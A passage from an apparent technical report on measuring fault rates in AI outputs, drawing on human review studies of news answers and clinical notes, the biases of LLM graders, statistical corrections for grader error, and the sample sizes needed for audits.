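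In 13 of the pilot's 17 cases, participants had trouble finding or generating suitable test data. In five, confidentiality, privacy or security rules hindered testing, sometimes by limiting access to the application. In four, the application didn't keep a detailed enough record of its intermediate steps. Most testers ran only a few hundred test cases, and many projects took 50 to 100 hours of work over two to four weeks. Human reviewers judged outputs in 13 or 14 of the cases (the foundation's report gives both numbers). IMDA and the foundation chose not to see the test results, so the pilot is useful evidence of how much work outside testing takes and how difficult it is, but not of how often the applications failed.

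Better access to a system can help a tester explain its faults. At Changi General Hospital, a tool that summarised medical reports also recommended when each patient should return for checks. The testing firm Softserve compared the tool's final output with an expert's. It also checked the facts the model had extracted, then ran them through the decision tree behind the medical guidelines. These extra checks could show whether a bad recommendation came from a misread report or from a later step.

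Outside reviewers often can't inspect the model itself. *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting* notes that the models behind medical scribes are proprietary, so evaluators have to rely on measuring outputs. This matters less when reviewing claim records, because a reviewer needs only the record and the complete file to decide whether the record is right. Anonymised files are more likely to cause problems, because a reviewer can't spot a wrong name if the insurer has blacked out all the names.

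A cheap compromise is for the inside team to review records every month and for an outside firm to mark a random subset of them once or twice a year, without seeing the inside team's marks. If the outside firm finds 5% of the subset faulty and the inside team found 2%, the insurer knows roughly how lenient its own reviewers are, or at least that the two groups read the rubric differently.

### Journalists reviewing news answers

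*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) reports one of the largest international reviews of AI answers. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, ran the study with the BBC. In May and June 2025, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put the same 30 news questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. The organisers hid the assistants' names, and 271 journalists marked 2,709 answers for accuracy, sourcing, context, editorialising and the separation of fact from opinion. They could mark each as having no issues, some issues or significant issues, or choose "don't know". A significant accuracy issue was one that could materially mislead the reader.

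The journalists found at least one significant issue in 45% of answers, and an issue of some kind in 81%. The assistants failed in different ways, as the shares of answers with significant issues show:

| Assistant | Any criterion | Sourcing | Factual accuracy | Context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 76% | 72% | 14% | 13% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% | 18% | 23% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% | 20% | 10% |
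| Perplexity | 30% | 15% | 16% | 10% |

Gemini was by far the worst overall because of its sourcing problems, which included giving no sources at all. It had the fewest serious factual errors, not counting altered quotations, which the journalists marked separately. The trade news site Advanced Television claimed in the headline of *Study* (2025) that AI "misrepresents news content 45% of the time". This overstates the finding, because only 20% of answers had a significant problem with facts or quotations.

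The choice of questions also affected the results. Excluding sourcing problems, 48% of answers about whether Trump was starting a trade war had a significant issue, compared with 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. The organisers took the questions from real searches and didn't pick them to be difficult, but they favoured topics that most of the broadcasters had covered. The 45% rate therefore applies to those 30 questions, and a different set could easily have produced 30% or 60%.

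The broadcasters didn't build the assistants, but a bad result suits them, since the report says that assistants draw readers away from publishers and calls on regulators to act. Hiding the assistants' names stops journalists from favouring one over another, but they could still be too hard on all four. Project teams checked that every significant issue had clear evidence and the right classification, but the EBU describes no similar check for faults in the answers that journalists had passed. It also doesn't mention a second journalist marking the same answer or give any measure of agreement, so readers can't tell how much the 45% depends on who did the marking.

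The BBC had run a smaller review a few months earlier, and the BBC's share of answers with significant issues fell from 51% in that review to 37% in the larger study. Part of that drop may come from easier questions. The larger study had to set its questions further in advance, so it probably included fewer fast-moving stories, which assistants are known to handle badly.

The EBU said in October 2025 that it wanted to continue the research on a rolling basis, but no second international round appears to have followed. The EBU was still using the 2025 figures at a UN event the next summer, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026). Those figures are for models that are now old, such as GPT-4o.

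A more recent test had a more encouraging result. The US broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, put 30 questions based on foreign propaganda to six chatbots and four search engines (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds*). One question was why Ukraine had bombed a monastery that Russia had in fact shelled. The chatbots mostly debunked the falsehoods, but the AI summaries above search results did worse (Huo, 2026, *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*). This doesn't show that the 45% has fallen, because an answer can reject a false premise and still have poor sources or missing context.

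### Doctors reviewing medical notes

AI scribes are closer to the insurer's assistant, since they also condense a messy source into a record that a busy professional has to check. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-month pilot at the University of California, Davis, in 2024. The 31 participating doctors used a scribe for 7,545 notes and reviewed 356 of them. They looked for omissions, hallucinations, bias and details from the conversation that the scribe had misattributed or included by mistake. They rated each error's severity from 0 to 5, based on the harm it could do if left uncorrected.

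Omissions were the most common fault, in 18% of notes, followed by hallucinations in 11.5%. Hallucinations were more likely to be dangerous. The doctors gave a rating of 4 or 5 to 9 of the 41 hallucinations but to only 7 of the 64 omissions. In all, 19 notes (5.3%) had an error rated 4 or 5, such as wrongly stating that a patient had diabetes. If the sample was typical, about 400 of the 7,545 drafts contained such an error.

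Doctors took a median of only 38 seconds to fill in the form, and they had been in the room, which makes omissions much easier to spot. But they were volunteers judging notes of their own visits, mostly from memory a few hours later, and no second person compared the notes with the recordings. Most of them reviewed fewer than the 20 notes they had agreed to, perhaps because they skipped the form on busy days. The 5.3% is a reasonable first estimate for that clinic and software, but it didn't come from an independent review.

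A Veterans Health Administration study with a stronger design used recordings of five staged primary care visits, from which 11 AI scribes and 18 clinicians wrote notes. According to NEJM Clinician, six raters scored each note without knowing who or what had written it, and some recordings had accented speech, background noise or speakers in masks. *AI ambient dictation falls short of human notes in primary care* (epocrates, 2026) reports that the AI notes scored lower than the human ones, by as much as 23 points on a 50-point scale.

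The veterans' study had blind raters and a human baseline, which the California pilot lacked. However, the study's scale combines accuracy with qualities such as organisation, so a low total doesn't always mean that a note was dangerous. The California severity ratings are more useful for estimating risk, despite the pilot's weaker design. An insurer could combine the two approaches by having blind reviewers rate the severity of faults in both the assistant's summaries and older ones written by staff.

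Trained experts agree more on some kinds of material than on others. *Assessing the quality of AI-generated clinical notes* evaluates a scribe it calls "our" platform, so the evaluation isn't independent, but two experts scored each note. Their agreement was high on every criterion in general medicine, obstetrics and orthopaedics, and only moderate on 6 of the 11 criteria in cardiology. An insurer might find a similar difference between simple theft claims and disputed fire claims, so it should calculate agreement separately for each.

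### Why reviewers miss errors

A reviewer who finds few faults may be reviewing a good system, or may have stopped looking closely. Psychologists call the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output automation bias. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises the research on it and distinguishes two kinds of error. People make errors of commission when they follow wrong advice, such as by accepting the invented plumber, and errors of omission when they miss a problem because the machine didn't flag it, such as the ten empty weeks.

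The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI's suggestions while annotating data. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra work, and also when they had a more favourable attitude to AI. Reviewers will therefore probably report fewer faults if a form requires them to write a paragraph for each fault but lets them mark an output "sound" with a single click.

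*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared members of the public with people at the US military academy at West Point. Participants made an identification, saw an AI's suggestion and could then change their answer. They switched to a wrong suggestion 9.0% of the time in one group and 3.9% in the other. An insurer's rates may be higher, because its handlers see the assistant's record before forming their own view. The experiment measured only errors of commission.

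Reviewers' expectations may matter as much. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) simulated this with AI models as reviewers, so its results only suggest how people might behave. The reviewers checked drafts, 30% of which were faulty. When told the true rate, all 40 looked something up, and no wrong figures reached the client. When told the rate was 3%, 29 of 40 looked nothing up, and a wrong figure reached the client in 22.5% of cases. Every reviewer that looked up a line exposing the wrong figure corrected it, so the failures came from not checking rather than from poor judgement. An insurer may get the same result from human reviewers if it tells them the assistant is 98% accurate.

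There is less evidence here about fatigue. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists' use of AI, notes that some earlier experiments found more reliance on the machine under time pressure and others found less. The insurer can use records with known faults to measure reviewers' fatigue, as well as to test handlers' attention, by comparing how many faults reviewers catch in the first and last hours of the day. *Counting the Bandages* warns that planted faults can make detection look better than it is, perhaps because they are more obvious than natural ones. A fall in the catch rate during the day would still be informative, even if the rate overstates how well reviewers detect natural faults.

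A test that plants faults for reviewers to find also needs sound records, because a reviewer who rejects everything would catch every fault. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) therefore recommends measuring both how often people catch errors and how often they leave correct output alone. It also describes an experiment on having the AI explain itself, a popular remedy. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's recommendations, whether right or wrong, and the teams were no more accurate than when they saw only the AI's answer and its confidence.

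Research summarised in *Trusting the Tool* suggests that explanations help when they make checking much easier than doing the task from scratch. The insurer could apply this by linking each field to the place in the file it came from. A reviewer who clicks on $42,000 and sees $4,200 on the scanned form will spot the error in seconds.

Having people decide before they see the AI's answer also reduces over-reliance. It takes longer, and people like it less than an easier interface, as *Usable Is Not Enough* (2026) points out. It would be hard to impose on handlers with 60 claims to get through, but it is practical for a reviewer with a sample of 400. It also helps catch omissions, which links can't do because a missing fact has no link to click. A reviewer who first reads the burst pipe file and lists the facts that affect cover will have written down the ten empty weeks before opening the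 summary.

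## Can software grade outputs, and how are its mistakes corrected?

The insurer's reviewers can read a few hundred records a month, but an automated grader can mark all 50,000. An automated grader is software, usually a language model, that marks outputs in place of a person. Researchers often call it an LLM judge. It makes mistakes, so the share of records it flags is a poor estimate of the fault rate until the insurer corrects that share using human labels.

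### Checking a summary claim by claim

A grader that looks for unsupported statements usually works in four steps. It splits the text into claims, searches the source for evidence on each one, decides whether the evidence supports the claim, and adds up the results. A mistake at any step changes the final rate:

| Step | Example of a mistake | Measured rate |
|---|---|---|
| Split | "A plumber confirmed that the pipe burst on 3 March" stays whole, and passes because the file confirms the burst and the date | Too low |
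| Search | The search misses a letter on page 40, so a supported statement looks invented | Too high |
| Judge | The grader accepts an early repair estimate that a later letter withdrew | Too low |
| Add up | The grader counts "can't tell" as a fault | Too high |

The first and third mistakes are common in practice. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) reports that its system passed complex claims on partial evidence and sometimes accepted outdated evidence. *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026) proposes that splitting claims more finely helps only when each part has its own matching evidence and a reliable verdict, because errors in the parts otherwise carry over to the whole.

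Failed searches can only raise the measured rate of unsupported statements, because the grader flags a supported statement when the search misses its evidence. If the search finds nothing about an invented plumber, the grader is still right to flag the statement. Suppose 100 summaries contain 800 statements, 8 of them unsupported, and the search misses the evidence for 2% of the other 792. The grader then flags about 16 supported statements along with the 8 unsupported ones, so the measured rate is 3% instead of 1%.

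A grader's small error rate on single statements can become a larger one on whole outputs. *HalluJudge* (Tantithamthavorn, Lin and colleagues, 2026) studied AI comments on code changes at the software company Atlassian, and counted a comment as hallucinated if any claim in it lacked support. Under that rule, a grader's false alarms build up across statements, just as an assistant's errors do. A grader that wrongly flags 1% of supported statements (99% specificity) can wrongly flag 7.7% of sound eight-statement summaries (92% specificity).

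In *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) tracked the evidence for 293 claims through a fact-checker built on a small open model. They first had it search small collections of relevant passages, where it found complete evidence for 226 of the 228 claims that had any. It answered "not enough information" for 34 claims that had a definite answer, even though the model had been given all the evidence for 33 of them. In 15 of those 33 cases, the model did not reach a verdict. In the other 18 it did, but the system's consistency rules overturned it.

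One claim was that Labor Day is incapable of honouring workers' contributions. The model read a sentence that refuted this and correctly reasoned that the claim was false, but then wrote "supported" in the verdict field. A rule changed the verdict to "not enough information" because no passage supported it. A better search would not have fixed this error, since the model already had the evidence it needed.

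The same system's accuracy fell by 17 to 29 percentage points when it had to search full collections, including about twenty million Wikipedia passages, and more elaborate search methods didn't recover the loss. A claim file is closer to the small collections, so the insurer can often skip the search and give the grader the whole file. It should not provide only the summary. In an example from *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026), a grader missed a fault when it didn't have the source passages and flagged it once it did.

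### Comparing repeated answers

Another method checks whether a model's repeated answers agree, as in the SimpleQA experiment in which models answered each question twice. It needs no source and rests on the theory that a model that is guessing will give different answers. If five runs on one file give the cause of loss as storm, escape of water, storm, fire and storm, a person should review the file.

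This method can't catch a falsehood that the model repeats every time. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) generated 15 more answers to each question that a model had answered wrongly. They called an error consistent if all the answers had the same meaning. They then tested how well semantic entropy, which measures how much the answers vary in meaning, detected the errors. For Llama 3.1 8B on science questions, it scored 0.88 on inconsistent errors and 0.46 on consistent ones, where 1 is perfect detection and 0.5 is chance.

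The models in that study are small and date from 2024. However, larger models in the same families made fewer varying errors but about as many repeated ones, so better models may not solve the problem. *The Detectability Gap* (2026) also found that repeated errors are harder to detect, and that the same prompt can produce a repeated error in one model and a varying one in another.

A second model can therefore help. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a consistent error. *Verify when Uncertain* (2025) saves money by consulting a second model only when the first model's answers agree moderately. But a falsehood that the first model repeats every time would never reach the second.

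Neither approach helps if the input is wrong. When the insurer's scanning software misreads a 1 as a 7, every run of every model that reads the scanned text will give the same wrong 7. A grader would have to look at the original image to catch the error.

### How often graders agree with people

Dasu, Kundu and Tan (2026), in *Refusing the Impossible*, tested whether models detect that a programming request can't be met, such as one that names a software package that doesn't exist. Claude Opus 4.6 graded 6,137 responses, and the researchers labelled 138 of them by hand. The grader's labels matched the human labels on 94% of those. It caught 42 of the 45 hallucinations, a sensitivity of 93%, and wrongly flagged 5 of the other 93 responses, a specificity of 95%. Its precision, the share of its flags that were right, was 42 out of 47, or 89%.

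These are good results, but the conditions were favourable. The grader had a note explaining what was wrong with each request. The researchers labelled the responses without seeing the grader's verdicts, but then re-examined every disagreement and none of the agreements, which could only raise the agreement rate. When the grader also had to classify how a model had hallucinated, it matched people only 67% of the time. With only 45 hallucinations in the sample, the true sensitivity could plausibly be from about 82% to 98%.

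The grader's precision also wouldn't carry over to the insurer. A third of the labelled responses were hallucinations, which is why most flags were correct. If only 3.3% of the outputs had been faulty, about 37% of the flags from a grader with the same sensitivity and specificity would have been correct.

At Atlassian, people labelled 32 of 143 comments as hallucinated. The best of eight graders, which used Gemini 3, had a precision and a recall of 0.85. Recall normally means sensitivity, but here it can't be the share of the 32 hallucinated comments that the grader caught, because catching 27 would give 0.84 and catching 28 would give 0.88. The figure is probably an average over hallucinated and sound comments, so it needs checking before anyone uses it as a sensitivity.

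Some graders find false statements much more accurately than others. In *MonperrusBench*, Monperrus (2026) asked language models for his biography, listed the false statements, and tested how well five graders could use the list to find them in each text. Their F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, ranged from 0.29 for GPT-4o mini to 0.93 for Gemini 3 Pro. However, a grader that works from a list of known falsehoods can't find ones that aren't on it.

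Good graders can handle long material. *RECLAIM* (2026) used Claude Sonnet 5 to grade 396 attempts by AI agents to reproduce the claims of machine learning papers. The grader could recalculate results from saved files, and it had an F1 score of 0.82 when compared with grades from people who hadn't seen its marks.

The worst results come from a live assistant that takes orders for a Singapore coffee brand, studied in *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026). In one batch of 100 test conversations, the assistant's automatic gate flagged nothing, while human reviewers confirmed 23 separate defects. In another batch, the gate caught 2 of 9 recurring problems.

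The language model behind the check had flagged many of the defects. In 220 conversations it wrote 125 notes about suspected bugs, 114 of them about the shopping cart or the order confirmation step. Its rubric had only three categories (intent, brand voice and personalisation), so it filed 113 of those 114 notes under brand voice. The rubric scores had no effect on the gate, which failed a conversation only if the assistant crashed, gave no response or broke a fixed rule. An insurer whose rubric has no category for omissions could have the same problem with the ten empty weeks.

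### Shared blind spots

Graders have known biases. Depending on the task, they may favour an answer because of its position, its length, or its resemblance to their own output. The insurer can shuffle the order of answers and compare results for long and short summaries, but errors the grader shares with the assistant are harder to find.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that graders overestimate the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, especially models from the same provider. When a grader would give the same wrong answer as the model, it marks that answer correct. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) describes the same risk in clinical text, where a grader and a system from one family may share gaps in their medical knowledge. The grader will then tend to miss the errors the system makes most often. *Do Before You Judge* (2025) similarly found that graders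 marked other models' answers more accurately on questions they could answer correctly themselves.

Using a grader from another company is sensible but may not be enough. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), two kinds of graders from different vendors made errors in the same places. Differences in the tasks may explain why Tan and colleagues found an overlap of only 9.6%. Their study tested factual questions, where models may have learned different falsehoods, while the 2026 study had graders apply written rubrics, which they may all have read too literally. For the insurer, a second vendor's model is more likely to detect an invented fact than to make up for a vague rubric.

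### Correcting the flagged rate

If the insurer knows its grader's sensitivity and specificity, it can work back from the flagged rate to the fault rate. Flags come from two sources. The grader flags faulty records at a rate equal to its sensitivity, and sound records at a rate of 1 minus its specificity:

flagged rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Collecting the terms that contain the true rate gives:

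flagged rate = true rate × (sensitivity + specificity − 1) + (1 − specificity)

and solving for the true rate gives:

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Epidemiologists call this correction the Rogan–Gladen estimator and use it to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test. Many papers on grading treat correct answers rather than faults as the thing to detect, which swaps sensitivity and specificity.

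Suppose the grader flags 6% of the month's records, with a sensitivity of 93% and a specificity of 97%. The estimate is (0.06 + 0.97 − 1) / (0.93 + 0.97 − 1) = 0.03 / 0.90, or 3.3%. In records:

| | Faulty | Sound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,550 | 1,450 | 3,000 |
| Passed | 117 | 46,883 | 47,000 |
| Total | 1,667 | 48,333 | 50,000 |

Nearly half of the flags are false, again because sound records far outnumber faulty ones.

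If the grader flagged only 3% of records, the estimate would be zero, because a grader with 97% specificity flags 3% of records even when all of them are sound. There could still be faults that the grader couldn't distinguish from its false alarms. Below 3%, the formula gives a negative number, which analysts usually replace with zero. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) did this whenever its classifier, which had a specificity of 91 out of 94, flagged less than 3.2%.

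The formula can't correct the results of a check that never flags anything, like the coffee brand's gate. Such a check has a sensitivity of 0% and a specificity of 100%, so the formula divides zero by zero.

### Why the corrected rate is uncertain

The insurer has to estimate sensitivity and specificity from records that people have labelled, and errors in those estimates carry over to the result. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give the approximate variance of the corrected rate. With t for the true rate, f for the flagged rate, and s and c for sensitivity and specificity, it is:

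[ f(1 − f)/n + t² × s(1 − s)/m₁ + (1 − t)² × c(1 − c)/m₀ ] / (s + c − 1)²

Here n is the number of records the grader marks, and m₁ and m₀ are the numbers of faulty and sound records that people have labelled. The first term shrinks as the grader marks more records, but the other two shrink only when people label more records.

If the insurer knew both error rates exactly, marking 50,000 records would give a 95% interval of 3.3% plus or minus 0.2 points. If it estimated them from 100 faulty and 300 sound records, the interval would be plus or minus 2.1 points, or roughly 1.2% to 5.4%. Almost all of the extra width comes from uncertainty about the specificity, because most of the month's records are sound. Under Lee and colleagues' rule for dividing the labels, the insurer would label about ten sound records for every faulty one.

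People could instead have labeled 400 random records directly. At a fault rate of 3.3%, that gives a margin of plus or minus 1.8 points, so using the grader made the estimate slightly worse. When faults are rare, a small improvement in specificity can greatly reduce the number of labels needed. With a specificity of 99% instead of 97%, the grader would need at best about 40% as many labels as direct review.

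Current graders often fail to reduce the number of human labels needed. Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, had eight models grade each other's answers to multiple-choice questions, in 56 pairs. Only 6 pairs would have saved human labels on a text benchmark, and none on a benchmark with images. The best pair needed about 69% as many labels as direct review. Claude Sonnet 5 judged 84% of GPT-5.5's answers correctly but needed four times as many labels, because most of those answers were right and a grader can score well by accepting nearly everything. Choi and colleagues also assumed that finding wrong answers to label takes no effort, which makes the graders look more useful than they are.

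Lee and colleagues found something similar on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers. None of the seven graders they tried beat direct human review there, but on an easier benchmark even GPT-4.1 mini did.

### Software marks everything, people mark a part

Those comparisons use human labels only to measure the grader. In a two-stage design, the grader labels every record, people label a random sample of them, and the human labels also count directly towards the fault rate.

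Suppose the grader flags 3,000 of the month's 50,000 records and people review 400 at random. The grader has flagged 26 of the 400, and people find 13 of those faulty, along with 1 of the 374 it passed. The human reviews alone give a fault rate of 14 out of 400, or 3.5%. But the sample contains slightly more flagged records than the month as a whole (6.5% against 6%). Applying the fault rates for flagged and passed records to the whole month gives 3,000 × 13/26 + 47,000 × 1/374, or about 1,626 faulty records, which is 3.3%.

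*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proved that methods of this kind are more precise than the correction formula when the human-labelled records are a random sample of the ones being graded. Prediction-powered inference, a simpler method of this kind, subtracts the grader's average error on the labelled records from the flagged rate. Here that gives 6% minus 12/400, or 3.0%. This estimate is unbiased, but it is less precise in this case because the method gives every flag full weight when only half are right.

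The approximate margins of error with 400 human labels are:

| Use of the labels | Margin of error |
|---|---|
| Measure the grader on 100 faulty and 300 sound records, then apply the correction formula | ±2.1 points |
| Review 400 random records without the grader | ±1.8 points |
| Review 400 random records and combine them with the grader's marks on all 50,000 | ±1.3 points |

Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, gives a formula for how many human reviews such a design needs. It depends on R², the share of the variation in human marks that the grader's marks predict. If people working alone would need n* reviews and the grader marks N records, the number of human reviews is:

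n = N / [1 + (N/n* − 1) / (1 − R²)]

In Kim's example, n* is 200 and R² is 0.7. With 2,000 automated marks, 65 human reviews are enough. More automated marks barely help after that, because the number of human reviews can never fall below n* × (1 − R²), which is 60. The insurer's grader catches 93% of faults, but so many of its flags are false that its R² is only about 0.46. It would cut the human reviews needed from 400 to about 216.

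People should review a larger share of the records on which the grader predicts human marks poorly. Kim considers 1,000 items, where the grader predicts human marks with an R² of 0.8 on half and 0.3 on the other half. The fewest reviews that match the precision of 200 human reviews alone are 94, with 33 from the first half and 61 from the second. Reviewing both halves at the same rate would take about 101, so the uneven split saves only about seven reviews.

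The insurer can reduce the margin of error further by sampling flagged and passed records separately. The standard rule, Neyman allocation, assigns reviews to each group in proportion to its size multiplied by its spread, where the spread for a fault rate r is √(r(1 − r)). About half of the flagged records and 0.25% of the passed ones are faulty, so the rule divides 400 reviews into roughly 156 flagged records and 244 passed ones. In theory, this cuts the margin to about 0.8 points.

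The 244 passed records would probably contain no faults, and the insurer might conclude that the grader misses nothing. *Speculative Evaluation of Stochastic LLMs* (2026) cites earlier work showing that Neyman allocation based on a small pilot can do worse than sampling the same number from every group. The insurer should therefore review more passed records than the rule suggests, especially if it also wants to know what the grader misses.

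Splitting labels equally among groups of answers can also make an audit less accurate. Choi and colleagues grouped GPT-5.5's answers by the model's stated confidence and simulated audits with 200 labels. The typical error was 4.6 points when every group got the same number of labels, and 2.5 points when larger groups got more. The model's confidence didn't have to be accurate for this to work, because they used it only to sort the answers into groups.

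*Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) gives a test for dividing a budget between human labels and software grading. If the share of uncertainty caused by having a limited number of human labels is larger than the share of the budget spent on them, the insurer should pay for more labels. Otherwise it should run the grader on more records.

### When the grader's error rates change

Labels are expensive, so an insurer might want to measure its grader in May and reuse the results in June. Whether this works depends on what has changed since May.

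Suppose the assistant gets worse and the true fault rate doubles from 3.3% to 6.7%, while the grader's sensitivity and specificity stay the same. The grader now flags 9% of records, and the correction formula gives the right answer, (0.09 − 0.03) / 0.90 = 6.7%. If the two-stage estimate reused May's human marks, it would give only about 4.9%, because it would still assume that only half of the flagged records are faulty. Lee and colleagues prefer the correction formula for this reason, even though it is less precise.

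The formula fails when the grader's error rates change. Suppose the true rate stays at 3.3%, but a new claim form lowers the grader's specificity from 97% to 95%. The grader flags 7.9% of records, and the formula, still using 97%, estimates the true rate at 5.5%. The insurer would wrongly think that its assistant had become much worse.

Weak graders magnify this error, because the formula divides any mismatch by sensitivity + specificity − 1 (Youden's J). The insurer's grader has a J of 0.9, so the drop in specificity adds about 2 points to the estimate. If J were 0.3, the same drop would add more than 6 points.

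Comparing two systems is riskier still, because a grader may find one system's errors easier to spot than the other's. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compared two small models on multiple-choice questions. The grader, Gemma 4 31B, had a similar J for both models on mathematics (0.64 and 0.67) but not on biology (0.18 and 0.53). In one case, using the grader's error rates on one model to correct both models' scores made the more accurate model appear, with high confidence, to be less accurate.

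Fiedler recommends reporting J for each system, and the difference between the two values, before trusting a corrected comparison. This requires human labels for both systems, so people must do much of the labeling that sharing one set of labels would have avoided. If the insurer is choosing between two versions of its assistant, it should have people label a random sample of outputs from each.

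## How many outputs must be checked?

The number depends on what the insurer wants to find out. A review of 400 records can show that the fault rate is closer to 3% than 10%. It is far too small to detect a rise from 3% to 4% since last month, and it provides almost no information about a fault that occurs once in 100,000 records.

### The range around 3%

The insurer's reviewers found 12 faulty records in a random sample of 400, but another 400 from the same month might have contained 8, or 17. A confidence interval gives the range of true rates that fit the result reasonably well. The Wilson interval, which suits small rates, is:

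(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed rate, n is the number of records reviewed, and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. For 12 faults in 400 records, the interval runs from 1.7% to 5.2%, or about 860 to 2,600 faulty records in the month.

The formula comes from testing every possible true rate against the result. If the true rate were 1%, finding 12 faults would be very unlikely, so the interval excludes 1%. If it were 5%, 12 faults would be low but not surprising, so the interval includes 5%. An insurer that calculates an interval this way every month will get one that contains the true rate about 95% of the time.

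The more familiar formula, p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), gives 1.3% to 4.7% here, which is close enough. It becomes unreliable with fewer faults. One fault in 50 records gives a range of −1.9% to 5.9%, and no faults gives a range of 0% to 0%, however small the sample. The Wilson interval can't go below zero, and the NIST statistics handbook page *Confidence intervals* cites research recommending it for nearly all sample sizes and rates.

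Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, simulated thousands of small evaluations and found that with 100 questions, the familiar formula's 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. Their simulated accuracies were spread evenly from 0% to 100%, and the formula does worse when faults are rare. With a true fault rate of 3% and 100 records, its interval contains that rate only about 80% of the time, compared with about 97% for the Wilson interval.

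Precision improves slowly, since halving the width takes about four times as many records:

| Records reviewed | Faults found | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3 | 1.0% to 8.5% |
| 400 | 12 | 1.7% to 5.2% |
| 1,600 | 48 | 2.3% to 4.0% |
| 6,400 | 192 | 2.6% to 3.4% |

The size of the month hardly matters. An insurer with 5 million records would get almost the same intervals from the same samples.

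McGrath and Burke (2024), in *Binomial Confidence Intervals for Rare Events*, argue that the margin of error for rare events should be judged relative to their rate. A margin of 1.7 percentage points is tolerable when the rate is around 30% but far too wide when it is around 0.1%. To estimate the rate to within about a fifth of its true value, the insurer has to find roughly 100 faults, which takes about 3,100 records at a rate of 3% and about 96,000 at a rate of 0.1%.

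The usable sample can be much smaller than the number of files drawn, because some error rates apply to only some files. The insurer's threshold for omitted facts is 3% of the files that contain a fact limiting cover, and only 4% of files contain one. A random sample of 400 files therefore includes about 16 of them. If one of those 16 has an omission, the interval for the omission rate is 1% to 28%, which is too wide to show whether the rate is below 3%.

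Suppose the insurer reads 10,000 random files to get 400 that count. Using Wilson's method with a 5% risk of error in each direction, it could conclude that the rate is below 3% if it found 6 or fewer omissions, and above 3% if it found 18 or more. Any number from 7 to 17 supports neither conclusion, so the insurer should decide beforehand what it will do in that case.

These intervals apply to simple random samples. Reweighted samples of flagged records and rates corrected for a grader's mistakes need their own margins.

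### When a review finds nothing

In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) explain that if a complication has not occurred in n operations, the upper 95% limit on its risk is about 3/n, provided n is more than 30. This "rule of three" also applies to checking records for faults. If the true fault rate is p, the chance that n independent records are all sound is (1 − p)ⁿ. With a rate of 1% and 300 records, that is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. So if 300 independent checks find no faults, the upper 95% limit on the true rate is about 1%.

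The rule also applies to the insurer's hard gate for injuries. If the assistant handles 300 known injury claims without a mistake, it could still miss 1% of injuries. With 1,000 injury claims a month, it would record 10 injured people as unhurt each month.

A fault that occurs once in 100,000 records turns up about once every two months at this insurer. To show that the rate is no higher than that, reviewers would have to check all the records from six months, 300,000 in total, and find no faults. At five minutes per record, this would take 25,000 hours. A team reviewing 400 records a month would wait 21 years, on average, to see its first example.

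Random review is a poor way to find a fault this rare. If the insurer knows what the fault looks like, software can search every record for signs of it, and people can read the matches. One such sign would be an injury field of "false" in a claim whose file mentions a hospital. If nobody has thought of the fault, the insurer will probably learn of it from a complaint.

The upper limit is also easy to misuse. Suppose the old version of the assistant had 15 faults in 1,000 records, and a new version has had none in 100. Comparing the old version's observed rate of 1.5% with the new one's upper limit of 3% would favour the old version, although the new one has done better so far. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns against mixing methods like this, and against multiplying upper limits, because the pessimism compounds.

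For example, the insurer might find no faults of some kind in 300 records, and a check might miss none of 300 planted ones. Multiplying the two upper limits, each 1 in 100, gives a risk of 1 in 10,000. Treating all rates as equally likely beforehand gives an average estimate of 1 in 302 for each, and multiplying those gives about 1 in 91,000. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (2002) recommends being "candid" rather than "conservative" by starting from whatever is already known about the rate and carrying the full range of uncertainty into later calculations. That is better advice for calculating risk, although the rule of three is still a good way to show that finding no faults doesn't mean there are none.

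### The cost of detecting a change

Suppose the fault rate was 3% last quarter and the insurer wants to know if it has risen to 4%. The power of a test is the probability that it detects a change of a given size when the change is real. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula for the sample size. For separate samples from two periods with fault rates p₁ and p₂, it becomes:

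n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

The 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm at 5%, and the 0.84 sets the power at 80%. The calculation gives about 5,300 records in each period. Detecting a rise to 5% would take about 1,500 records in each period, and detecting a rise to 6% would take about 750.

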